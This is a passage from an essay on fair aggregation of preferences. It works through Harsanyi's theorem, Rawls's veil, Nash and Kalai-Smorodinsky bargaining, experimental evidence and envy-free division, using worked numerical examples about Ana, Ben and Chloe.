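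Harsanyi's own argument for equal weights relied on the equal-chance test he put to the millionaire, which the next section examines. Others fix the weights by giving every agent's utility function the same range. That approach raises problems about measuring utility, as does Sen's objection that these utilities may not measure well-being at all. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism but acknowledge that they do not show that society must weight everyone equally. In a note to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi conceded that further postulates could keep other considerations out of the weights only to the extent that we can compare utilities objectively, without relying on anyone's value judgements. Someone can therefore accept the whole proof and still say there is no neutral way to merge utility functions.

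### Separate persons

If society moves from R to Q because Q has the higher total, Ben gains 5, Ana loses 2 and Chloe loses 1. A single person who accepted a loss of 3 for a later gain of 5 would be prudent, like someone who visits the dentist. But here Ana and Chloe bear the losses while Ben gets the gain. Rawls argued that utilitarians take the principle of choice for one person and extend it to a whole society, as if all its members were one person. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) quotes his verdict: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

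Defenders of utilitarianism reply that many arguments for it do not treat society as a single person. Harsanyi's theorem seems to be a borderline case. Its unanimity condition keeps the agents distinct, but the theorem also requires society's preferences to satisfy axioms meant for one rational agent. A follower of Rawls can object to that requirement.

In the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's version of the complaint, Ana has only one life, and Ben's gain does not compensate her for her loss. Chappell and Meissner answer that Ben has only one life too, and that giving Ana a veto over every loss would assume that other people's interests needn't matter to her. They add that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts some uncompensated losses, and that Rawls's theory often demands them. These replies show that uncompensated losses aren't always wrong, but not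 that a higher total is enough to justify them. Ana could accept a tax that helps the worst-off and still reject a move from R, where all three have 5, to Q, where she has 3 and Ben has 10.

A related worry is that adding utilities treats people as interchangeable containers of utility. Someone with enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people could then be as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell answers that each person's happiness is a distinct good, not just part of a valuable total, so the rescuer should feel torn and should regret the death even after making a justified choice. A utilitarian can accept this without changing any sum, so it doesn't answer objections to the sum itself.

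Another objection to maximising a sum of utilities is that it lets many small benefits outweigh one large harm. In a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him from an hour of severe pain would interrupt a football match for a great many viewers. Most people would rescue him however many were watching. Derek Parfit tested this kind of intuition with the rule that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people applied this rule once for each person, everybody would gain a year. If it gave the minute to everyone else each time instead, everybody would gain about two years, because a million minutes is about two years.

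Parfit's argument works because each member of the community takes a turn on both sides, so everyone comes out ahead, but Jones gets no such turn. Chappell and Meissner argue that the value of each choice does not depend on the others, so what is better when repeated a million times must be better once. That follows if the value of a choice is the total of its benefits, which Scanlon's side denies. The utilitarian may do better to criticise the alternatives. A society that always gave priority to the worst-off person would have to give the most miserable person on Earth a lollipop rather than avert a pandemic that would spare that person.

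### The utility monster

Nozick also imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If Ana benefited ten times as much as her column shows, her utilities would be 100, 30, 50 and 40. The totals would be 104 for P, 44 for Q, 60 for R and 52 for S, so a society that weighted everyone equally would choose P, the arrangement that Ben and Chloe like least.

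In the forum discussion, the post's author suggested multiplying the monster's utility by a small coefficient, which Harsanyi's theorem permits. If Ana's numbers are large only because somebody used a smaller unit, dividing them by ten corrects the mistake. But if she really gains ten times as much, dividing by ten counts her gains at a tenth of their size, which a utilitarian who gives equal weight to equal gains cannot do.

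*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) distinguishes monsters by how their utility grows as they receive more goods. A monster whose gains diminish gets priority only until the next unit would benefit someone else more. Barta finds this acceptable, as we don't mind when a tall person gets more food or a badly injured person is treated first. A monster whose gains never diminish could go on absorbing goods forever, and Barta excludes it because nobody can be obliged to supply infinite goods. But a society with a hundred loaves could give all of them to such a monster, and maximising the sum of utilities would require it to. Other people are better protected by the fact that human gains commonly diminish, which makes such a monster unlikely. Nozick, however, needed only to show what utilitarians would have to do if one existed.

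### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that society's preferences must satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Suppose Ana and Ben both want an indivisible good, which gives a utility of 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Society can give it to Ana or toss a coin for it. Total utility is 1 either way, so a society that adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

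A utilitarian may toss the coin to break the tie, but Diamond's claim is stronger. If the good is worth 1.01 to Ana and 1 to Ben, giving it to Ana yields 1.01 and the toss yields 1.005 on average, so the sum favours giving it to Ana. Somebody who shares Diamond's intuition would still toss. This conflicts with the independence axiom, since a society that is indifferent between "Ana gets it" and "Ben gets it" must also be indifferent between either outcome and any gamble on the two. Harsanyi thought this substitution of equally good prospects was the decisive assumption for cardinal utility.

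Mongin and Pivato describe his two replies to Diamond and the responses to them. One reply was that people who judge on society's behalf should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example tests whether the axioms are standards of rationality. Mark Machina, a decision theorist, illustrated the same intuition with a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them, which doesn't seem irrational.

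Harsanyi's other reply was that a "great lottery of life" had already determined who would be Ana and who would be Ben, giving each a fair chance, so a second lottery would add nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues have responded that lotteries over who one is need not obey the same axioms as lotteries over what one gets. Harsanyi's reply also seems a poor answer to give Ben, who is now certain to lose when he could have had an even chance.

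Diamond's case is also a problem for egalitarians, because equal chances and equal results can conflict. In an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives Ana 3 and Ben 1 for certain, while under another a coin toss decides who gets 4 and who gets 0. The toss gives them equal prospects, 2 each on average, but always leaves a wider gap between them. Mongin and Pivato also compare a toss for 81 and 9 with a toss for 64 and 25. Both agents prefer the first, which is worth 45 to each on average against 44.5 for the second. An egalitarian who adds the square roots of utilities after the toss, so that gains to the worse-off count for more, gets 12 for the first and 13 for the second, and so chooses the second against both agents' preferences.

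Bargaining can also lead agents to choose a lottery. A commenter on the forum post imagined two agents, one that cares only about turning most of the universe into paperclips and another that cares only about turning most of it into staples. If they fought, each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. Giving either one the universe for certain leaves the other worse off than fighting would, whereas an even lottery improves the prospects of both. But no weighted sum of their utilities ranks that lottery above both certain outcomes. Another participant pointed to an existing proposal to choose society's utility function by coin toss. This gives the agents even chances, but the first commenter objected that they must choose the odds themselves, since the resulting utility function does not represent their joint preference for a fair toss.

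Someone who gives up the expected-utility axioms for society can still derive a sum from premises that don't mention risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain a second theorem that Harsanyi endorsed, which Marcus Fleming had proved in 1952. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, which is better does not depend on how anyone else is doing. With at least three people and some technical conditions, we can use a small gain to Ana as a unit, mark off equally good gains to Ben and Chloe, and count the units to get a sum. Diamond's toss does not affect this argument, but the weights enter at the first step, because to mark off Ben's gains we must first judge which of them matter as much as Ana's.

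### When agents disagree about the facts

So far every agent has accepted the same probabilities, as people do when they toss a fair coin. For most choices, agents have to form their own probabilities. The standard theory for that case, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, derives both a utility function and a set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. Harsanyi's theorem no longer holds when agents form their own probabilities.

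Suppose Ana thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and Ben thinks it is 0.4. They consider a bet in which Ana gains 20 units of utility and Ben loses 25 if it rains, while Ben gains 20 and Ana loses 25 if it stays dry. Each expects to gain (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 25) = 2, so both want to bet. But their total utility falls by 5 whether or not it rains. A society that adds their utilities with equal weights must therefore oppose a bet they both want, whatever probability it assigns to rain.

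In 1995 Mongin proved a theorem that makes the conflict general. Suppose that two agents and society all satisfy Savage's axioms, that society respects the agents' unanimous preferences over uncertain prospects, and that the agents agree about at least one pair of prospects. If the agents have different utility functions, they must then have identical probabilities. With two possible states, such as rain and dry weather, society's expected utility has two terms, one for each state. The weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities has four, because each agent has their own probability and utility for each state. The two expressions can match for every prospect only if the agents share their probabilities, or share their utilities, or if one agent's weight is zero. A zero weight would make the other agent a dictator, which the requirement to prefer every Pareto improvement rules out. Hylland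 and Richard Zeckhauser had already derived dictatorship in 1979 from axioms of social choice theory. Weakening Savage's axioms helps little, because the impossibility persists even if we require only that a prospect with a better outcome in every state is better.

Unanimity may be the premise to give up. Ana and Ben agree on the bet only because they disagree about the chance of rain, and at least one of them is misjudging the odds. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should follow unanimous preferences only between prospects that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. Society then no longer has to follow Ana and Ben's shared preference about the bet. With this restriction, society's utility for outcomes is again a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and its probability for any event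 is a weighted average of theirs. The weights need not be equal in either case.

Mongin and Pivato show that the restriction does not remove every spurious agreement. In their example, Ana and Ben initially assign probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 to three possible states. Ana then learns that the third state is false, and Ben learns that the first is false. Ana now assigns about 0.96 to the first state, Ben assigns about 0.96 to the third, and both assign about 0.04 to the middle one. One prospect gives both of them 100 in the first and third states, and another gives both 100 only in the middle state. Ana and Ben agree that the first prospect has about a 96 per cent chance of giving them 100, so the restricted rule requires society to choose it. But their combined information rules out the first and third states, so the first prospect will give them nothing.

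If Ana and Ben told each other what they had learned, they would both switch to the second prospect. Harsanyi allowed for this kind of solution in 1955, when he suggested in a note that his postulates could refer to the preferences people would have with perfect information. The forum post's author made a similar proposal. This approach resolves the three-state example and, with perfect information about the weather, the bet on rain. The drawback is that society then follows what Ana and Ben would want if they knew more, which may be something neither wants now.

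Alternatively, society could ignore preferences over uncertain prospects and add up utilities only for final outcomes. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that no outcome is final, because what counts as an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, "Ben gets the larger room" is an uncertain prospect if the room's roof might leak. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which an observer keeps reversing the choice between the same two options as the description becomes more detailed.

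## The view that fair terms are those every agent could accept

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not determine the welfare weights, and Ben and Chloe have no reason to accept whatever weights Ana proposes. Social contract theorists instead look for terms that all three would agree to. If everyone has agreed, nobody can complain that the others have imposed their values on them.

However, what people agree to depends on what they know and on how well they would do without a deal. Ana will hold out for P if she would do well enough without one. Harsanyi and Rawls address this by supposing that the agents do not know who they will be, so nobody can tailor the terms to their own advantage. Bargaining theorists let the agents know who they are and look for the terms that rational people in that position would accept.

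### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi's method, the equal-chance test he put to the millionaire, gives the chooser, whom economists call the impartial observer, a one-in-three chance of being each of Ana, Ben and Chloe, with that person's tastes as well as position. The observer picks Q, which has the highest average.

This gives the argument for equal weights that the aggregation theorem lacked, since each person's weight is now the observer's probability of being that person. But the weights are equal only because the observer is assumed to have an equal chance of being each person. Someone who thought Ana should count double could make the observer twice as likely to be Ana as anyone else.

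Rawls starts from nearly the same idea but arrives at a different rule. The parties in his "original position" choose principles for the basic institutions of a society they will have to live in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they do not know their class, their talents or even their conception of a good life, nor the wealth or history of their society. They know only general facts, such as how markets and human psychology work. Rawls argues that they would use *maximin*, which means choosing the distribution whose worst position is best. Among the four arrangements, maximin selects R.

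Unlike Harsanyi's observer, who knows the odds, the parties behind Rawls's veil have no probabilities, and Rawls denies that their ignorance entitles them to treat all positions as equally likely. He admits that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions, but defends it here because the parties have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and because other principles might leave them in a position they could hardly accept.

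Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd choices. For example, someone with a dull job in New York would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash. He also argued that the parties cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state them, since a maximin chooser behaves as if the worst position were practically certain. In the table, such a chooser acts like someone sure of being Ana under Q and S, but sure of being Ben or Chloe under P. Rawls held that he had recommended maximin only for a single choice of institutions under the conditions just described, not for decisions such as whether to take a plane.

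People's dislike of risk isn't enough to defend maximin, even when the stakes are this high, because Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles, so an agent's dread of destitution already shows up as a very low number for destitution. The defender needs a reason for further caution. Rawls's best one seems to be that the parties are making a commitment, and must choose terms they can honour whoever they turn out to be. Under Q, Ana has to live with 3 so that Ben can have 10, knowing that R would have given her 5. Commitment also helps answer the old complaint that an agreement among people who all have the same information is really one person's choice, since a lone gambler doesn't have to ask whether the loser will keep to the deal.

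Rawls would also object to the table because he does not apply his principle to utilities. He compares people's shares of *primary goods*, the things people need whatever their plans, such as rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. If Ana has only 3 under Q because her tastes are expensive, while her income and rights match everyone else's, she is not among the worst-off in his sense. He also gives equal basic liberties priority over the "difference principle", which requires inequalities in income and power to benefit the worst-off as much as possible. The parties therefore can't give up their votes for a higher income. R is the maximin choice for these utilities, but whether Rawls would choose it depends on facts about the three people that the table leaves out.

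Nobody has ever been behind such a veil, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds no one. Rawls accepted that such an agreement creates no new obligations. According to the encyclopedia, he saw the original position as a thought experiment that helps us work out what follows from convictions we already hold, including that class and talent should not decide who gets which rights. This answers Dworkin's objection only for people who hold those convictions.

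### Bargaining with full knowledge

In John Locke's version of the contract, the parties know who they are. According to the encyclopedia, Locke expected all women, and all men without enough property, to give up their equal political rights in exchange for the benefits of government. Rawls blamed this result on the parties' knowledge, which lets the stronger ones use their "threat advantage" to extract good terms. Bargaining theorists let the parties keep that knowledge and try to specify exactly how much it should affect the terms.

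The mathematician John Nash gave the standard treatment in 1950. His agents face a set of possible agreements, including agreements to hold a lottery, and a disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. He wanted a rule that selects one agreement for every such problem, and he required it to satisfy four axioms:

- The rule never selects an agreement if another would be a Pareto improvement on it.
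- If the problem looks the same when the agents swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Changing the zero point or the unit of one agent's utility function makes no difference to the agreement selected.
- If some agreements that the rule did not select become unavailable, and the disagreement point stays the same, the rule selects the same agreement as before. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

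Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. For agents with utilities *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and fallbacks *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, it considers agreements that leave nobody below their fallback and selects the one with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

The proof for two agents starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains. We can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and this agreement is (1, 1). No possible agreement can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of it and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So all the possible agreements lie inside the triangle of non-negative pairs with a total of at most 2. That triangle is symmetric, so by the first two axioms the rule selects (1, 1) from it. Removing the points that the agents can't reach leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence the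 rule still selects it.

If Ana, Ben and Chloe each get 0 without an agreement, the products of their utilities are 40 for P, 120 for Q, 125 for R and 140 for S, so Nash's rule picks S. Multiplying Ben's column by ten multiplies every product by ten, so S still wins. The rule thus avoids the problem with simple addition, because it needs no welfare weights or comparisons between persons. Anyone who claims there is no neutral way to merge utility functions has to explain where this one is partial, most likely in its axioms or its disagreement point.

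Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the independence axiom in 1975. Suppose Ana and Ben can have 75 each, 100 for one and 0 for the other, or any lottery among these, and both get 0 if they disagree. Nash's rule gives them 75 each. Now an option worth 100 to Ana and 70 to Ben replaces the even split. For any amount Ana gets, Ben can now get at least as much as he could before. For instance, if Ana gets 75, a lottery can give Ben 77.5. Yet Nash's rule now selects the new option, so the improvement in Ben's opportunities lowers his payoff from 75 to 70.

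Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with the requirement that this never happens. For two agents, only one rule satisfies both this requirement and the other axioms. It gives each agent the same fraction of their best possible gain, which in this example is about 77 each. We can extend the idea to more agents by making the smallest fraction as large as possible. The best possible gain is 10 each for Ana and Ben, and 5 for Chloe. The smallest fraction any of them gets is 20 per cent under P, 30 under Q, 50 under R and 40 under S, so this rule picks R.

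The drawback is that options nobody will get can affect the result. If P becomes unavailable, Ana's best possible gain drops from 10 to 5. S then gives her 80 per cent of it, Ben 70 per cent of his and Chloe all of hers, so the rule switches from R to S. Ana got 5 instead of 4 because P was available, even though the rule was never going to choose it. Whether that is unfair depends on whether one thinks Ana gives up more when she had more to hope for. I see no way to decide this from the three agents' preferences alone.

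Nash's proof allows lotteries, and so far the three have chosen only among four fixed arrangements. If they can also agree on a lottery, the results change, particularly under the second rule. The table shows each rule's choice for two disagreement points, with the expected utilities of Ana, Ben and Chloe:

| Rule | Disagreement point | Lottery selected | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0, 0, 0) | S 87%, P 7%, Q 6% | 4.4, 6.8, 4.7 |
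| Nash | (3, 1, 1) | S 69%, P 31% | 5.9, 5.5, 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0, 0, 0) | Q 51%, P 46%, S 3% | 6.2, 6.2, 3.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3, 1, 1) | P 51%, Q 40%, S 9% | 6.6, 5.7, 3.1 |

Under both rules, Ana does better when her fallback is 3 and the others' is 1.

### Whether a better fallback should earn more

The same thing happens without lotteries. Suppose Ana has a decent flat to go back to, so the disagreement point is (3, 1, 1). The products of the gains are now 7 for P, 0 for Q, 32 for R and 24 for S. Nash's rule now selects R instead of S, which raises Ana's utility from 4 to 5 and lowers Ben's from 7 to 5, even though nobody's preferences among the four arrangements have changed.

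This is plausible as a prediction, because people who can walk away usually do get better terms, but it is harder to defend as an account of fairness. Suppose that all three fallbacks are 0 again, but Ana can threaten to play the drums every night if the talks fail, which would reduce Ben's fallback to −5. The product is then 250 for R and 240 for S, so the threat wins her the same improvement as the spare flat did. This happens because Nash's formula takes account of the fallbacks but not how people came by them.

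The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had proposed in 1955 that game theory could settle a similar dispute between a pianist and a trumpeter in neighbouring flats. The trumpeter would rather have both play at once than neither, while the pianist would rather have neither play than both. For this reason, Braithwaite's solution, which differs from Nash's, gave the trumpeter considerably more evenings. Rawls answered that giving to each according to their threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

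David Gauthier tried to meet this objection in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargaining rule minimises the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a fraction of what they could have gained. This is equivalent to making the smallest fractional gain as large as possible. He also ruled that a person's fallback may not include any advantage gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. Ana's drumming therefore doesn't count, but her spare flat does if she came by it without harming anyone. Gauthier's reason is that Ana could have had the flat without Ben and Chloe, so a deal that ignored it would require her to give up something she could have had without them in order to cooperate. He thought that rational people would keep to a bargain only if it met this condition.

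Gauthier's restriction deals with threats but not with misfortune. Sen pointed out in 1970 that unemployed workers may accept terrible wages because they would starve without a job. An employer who did nothing to cause their poverty satisfies the restriction, yet the workers' low fallback still weakens their claim. People with nothing to offer others are in an even weaker position, since nobody needs their agreement. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage does not cover people with severe congenital disabilities. Many critics consider this sufficient reason to reject his theory as an account of justice, even if it correctly describes what self-interested people have reason to agree to.

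### What groups chose behind a veil

Whether people would choose as Harsanyi or Rawls expected is partly an empirical question. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they drew from Rawls, namely that people behind a veil would agree unanimously and that they would choose to maximise the position of the worst-off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report on 98 experiments with groups of five students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

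In the basic version, the students read about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a guaranteed floor, and maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. After a comprehension test, each student made four practice choices for money, drawing a slip at random to learn which of five income classes they were in. The group then discussed the principles and voted by secret ballot. A unanimous choice determined which distributions the experimenters could use to pay the group, and the students were again assigned to classes at random. If the group did not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

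Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The other seven were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes. Including a few groups that decided by majority, 81 groups chose a principle. About three-quarters chose to maximise the average income with a floor under incomes, ten chose to maximise the average alone, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income.

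If we treat the numbers for Ana, Ben and Chloe as incomes, a floor of 4 rules out P and Q and selects S, which has a higher average than R. A floor of 3 would select Q, and a floor of 5 would select R. Agreeing on the principle therefore leaves much of the dispute unresolved, and the groups did set different floors. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American sites and about $19,700 in Warsaw.

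These results count against Harsanyi less than they seem to. He wanted to maximise average utility, whereas the students could only maximise average income. If an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, an expected-utility maximiser may well want an income floor. The evidence against Rawls is also limited, because the groups were playing for small sums, $1 for every $10,000 of income, and nobody risked an intolerable life. The experimenters tried to make bad outcomes more vivid by widening the range of payoffs in some sessions, and by giving students $40 in others and letting them divide up losses from it, but losing part of $40 is still much less serious than being born into poverty.

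The students' reasons are perhaps more informative than the vote. Many wanted both to keep people from starving and to preserve the incentive to work. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, had made a similar point against Rawls by comparing the choice to fire insurance. We insure our houses to rule out a calamity, not to make the worst outcome as good as possible regardless of what we give up. Maximin would forbid a small loss to the worst-off for the sake of a very large gain to others, even if the worst-off already had an acceptable life.

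The veil in the laboratory was also thin, because the students knew their own talents and ambitions. One said that he or she planned to be making "a hell of a lot of money" after fifty. Agreement after a long discussion also does not prove that people have reasoned impartially. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) found that deliberation made people more egalitarian, which they attributed mainly to people starting to identify with the group. In an experiment by Michael Kurschilgen, described in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, asking people to state their moral views behind a veil made them less selfish but pushed their judgements of fairness further apart. So impartial people may still disagree about what is fair.

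Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the Frohlich and Oppenheimer procedure with groups of AI agents built on language models. In 29 of 33 groups, the agents agreed to maximise average income with a floor, compared with 23 of 34 groups in the human baseline. The results varied with the models and the language used. With models from Chinese developers, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, against 4 of 33 with American models. When the agents' role descriptions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, against 4 of 34 in English. Such replications provide evidence about the models, but they can't show what terms people would accept.

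### Sums against products

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the utilitarian sum with the Nash product. They asked American adults, recruited online, to imagine a health department considering three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal would shorten waits or journeys, cut the cost of a visit, or lengthen lives, by amounts that could differ between groups. In one example, the first proposal saves the groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second saves them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saves each of them $51. The second has the largest sum, 203, and the third has the largest product.

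In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The proposal with the largest sum differed from the one with the largest product in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios. The researchers tested 18 of these, collecting 216 responses in each of four conditions. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 responses (54 per cent) matched the product and 37 (17 per cent) matched the sum. When they saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, 165 (76 per cent) matched the product and 26 (12 per cent) matched the sum, even though the chart should, if anything, have favoured the sum. Participants also preferred the proposal with the largest product to the maximin proposal where those two differed.

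The numbers alone were evidently hard to work with. Even where the sum and the product recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses picked it without a chart, compared with 97 of 132 with the bar chart. The word "compromise" may also have affected the choices, because it suggests giving something to everyone, and a person could think that one proposal was the best compromise and another the best policy. In the main scenarios, a benefit of 1 is almost nothing, and multiplying the benefits heavily penalises a proposal that gives one group so little. People may therefore mainly have been objecting to leaving one group out.

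Moore and colleagues interpret the preference for the product as support for contractualism, the view that morality rests on agreement. But they also note that maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. If the benefit to a group grows roughly as the logarithm of its saving on a medical bill, so that the first few dollars help much more than the last few, a utilitarian who adds up benefits will choose the same proposals as Nash's rule.

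## The view that fairness means no agent prefers another's share

A division satisfies *no-envy* if no agent would rather have another's share than their own. Ana compares her share with Ben's using her own utility function, and Ben does the same using his. Unlike sums, products and maximin, this test of fairness doesn't combine the agents' utilities into one verdict.

This view is the most direct answer to the complaint that an arrangement can only be best according to somebody's utility function. Each agent judges the shares by their own function, so Ana never has to estimate how much Ben enjoys what he has, and nobody has to decide how much her gains count against his.

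Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, credits the no-envy condition to the economist Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967, although Jan Tinbergen had written a few pages about it in 1953 after discussing it with the physicist Ehrenfest. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, studied it alongside Pareto optimality. If *z*ᵢ is agent *i*'s bundle of goods, no-envy requires that *u*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*z*ⱼ) for every pair of agents *i* and *j*. The word "envy" is misleading, because someone can prefer a neighbour's share without resenting the neighbour for having it.

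### Dividing wine and bread

Suppose Ana and Ben share four bottles of wine and four loaves of bread. Ana values each bottle at 3 and each loaf at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. Here are four ways to divide the goods:

| Division | Ana values her share at | Ana values Ben's at | Ben values his share at | Ben values Ana's at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bottles and two loaves each | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
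| Wine to Ana, bread to Ben | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Wine and one loaf to Ana, three loaves to Ben | 13 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Everything to Ana | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The equal split is envy-free but wasteful, since both would gain if Ana swapped her bread for Ben's wine. Giving everything to Ana is Pareto optimal, but Ben envies her. The second and third divisions are both Pareto optimal and envy-free.

If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, a rule that maximises the sum would give him everything, but he would still prefer his own share in the second division, by 120 to 40. Squaring his totals makes no difference either, because no-envy depends only on how each agent ranks the shares.

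The third row shows that no-envy may leave much undecided. Ana could have all the wine and up to one and a third loaves before Ben started to prefer her share. Both want that bread, and the test does not determine how to divide it within that limit.

### Equal budgets and trade

A market in which everyone starts with the same budget reaches an efficient, envy-free division, at least under standard assumptions. Suppose Ana and Ben each have two bottles of wine and two loaves of bread, and trade at the same prices. Ana wants to spend everything on wine, and Ben wants to spend everything on bread. If a bottle costs twice as much as a loaf, each person's goods are worth six loaves. Ana can buy three bottles, but Ben wants six loaves and only four exist, so the price of wine has to fall. When a bottle costs the same as a loaf, Ana buys four bottles, Ben buys four loaves, and nothing is left over.

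Nobody envies anybody in such a market because everyone could have afforded everyone else's purchases. Ben's four loaves cost exactly what Ana had to spend, and she chose the wine. The outcome is also efficient. Any bundle an agent strictly prefers to their own must cost more than their budget, or they would have bought it. Any bundle they like equally must cost at least their whole budget, or they could have bought it and spent the remaining money on something more. A Pareto improvement would therefore cost more in total than all the available goods.

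Prices that clear the market exist if people always want more and their preferences are *convex*, meaning roughly that a mixture of two equally good bundles is never worse than either. Varian showed that without convexity there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free.

The common prices matter as much as the equal start. Suppose Chloe, who has the same tastes as Ana, joins them with two bottles and two loaves of her own. If Ana and Ben make their swap before Chloe can trade, Ana has four bottles and Chloe still has two bottles and two loaves. Chloe values Ana's share at 12 and her own at 8, so she envies Ana. In a market open to all three, a bottle would cost two loaves. Ana and Chloe would each get three bottles and Ben would get all six loaves, so nobody would envy anyone.

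Ben does well in that market because only he prefers bread. His six loaves are worth 18 on his scale, while Ana's three bottles are worth 9 on hers. A defender of no-envy can point out that the scales differ, and that Ana could have bought the six loaves but didn't want them. If the scales were comparable, a Rawlsian or a utilitarian might still ask why Ben should profit from his unusual tastes.

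Equal budgets reflect the view that fairness depends on what people have to spend, however much satisfaction they get from it, so a utility monster would get no more than anyone else. The *Editors' Note* to an essay by Varian reports that Dworkin's 1981 ideal of equality of resources relies heavily on the work of Foley and Varian. But we cannot infer from people's preferences that their budgets should be equal. If Ana had made the wine herself, she might reasonably refuse to start from an equal split. Thomson explains that market trade from an unequal but envy-free division can create envy, even between two people, so starting from such a division is not a safe alternative.

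### When people differ in productivity

When people only have to divide goods that already exist, an efficient division always leaves at least one person who envies nobody. If everyone envied someone, we could follow the chain of envy until it returned to somebody already on it. Giving each person in that loop the share they envy would make them all better off, so the division could not have been efficient.

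This argument fails once people have to produce the goods. Suppose Ana can bake ten loaves in a day and Ben only one. Ana values a day off as much as six loaves, and Ben values one as much as two. Efficiency requires Ana to work, since she produces more than enough bread to make up for her lost leisure, and Ben to rest, since his one loaf wouldn't make up for his. (An efficient arrangement could have Ben working only if he got no bread at all, and then he would certainly envy Ana.)

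That leaves ten loaves to share. Ana will envy Ben, who has the day off, unless she gets at least six more loaves than he does, so she needs at least eight. Ben will envy Ana unless she gets at most two more than he does, so she can have at most six. No division meets both conditions. If Ana gets seven, each would rather be in the other's place, but they cannot simply trade places, because Ben would bake one loaf where Ana bakes ten.

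Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved in 1974 that efficient, envy-free allocations may not exist in economies as simple as this one. They can still exist when people differ in productivity. Thomas Piketty showed that, with a linear technology, they do exist if less productive people always need more compensation for giving up leisure. If Ben valued a day off at six loaves and Ana at two, Ana could have anything from six to eight loaves without either envying the other.

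Economists have proposed several replacements for no-envy in these cases, and they divide the ten loaves very differently:

| Proposal | Ana, who works | Ben, who rests |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns their own time | 10 | 0 |
| Each owns half of everyone's time | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference bundle without leisure | 6 | 4 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference bundle with a day off | 8 | 2 |

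The first row follows from Varian's adjusted test. Ben may complain about Ana's share only if he would still want it after working long enough to produce what she produced. He could not bake ten loaves in a day, so he has no complaint even when he gets nothing. Thomson objects that the test lets talented people keep all the benefits of their talent, which may be fair if they earned their skills through long training but is harder to defend if they were born with them.

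Ana's working day is worth ten loaves and Ben's is worth one. In the second row, each of them owns half of both days, so each has a budget of 5.5 loaves. Ben buys a day off for one loaf and has 4.5 left. Because of Ana's talent, a day off would cost her ten loaves, far more than she thinks it is worth, so she works and gets 5.5. She would much rather have Ben's share.

Pazner and Schmeidler's own reply, published in 1978, was *egalitarian equivalence*. An allocation satisfies it if everyone finds their own share exactly as good as the same reference bundle. If Ana works for six loaves and Ben rests with four, each is as well off as they would be with six loaves and no leisure. They could not both have that bundle, because together they can bake at most eleven loaves. Thomson doesn't think this matters much, since theories of bargaining and social choice also involve judging outcomes against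 hypothetical cases.

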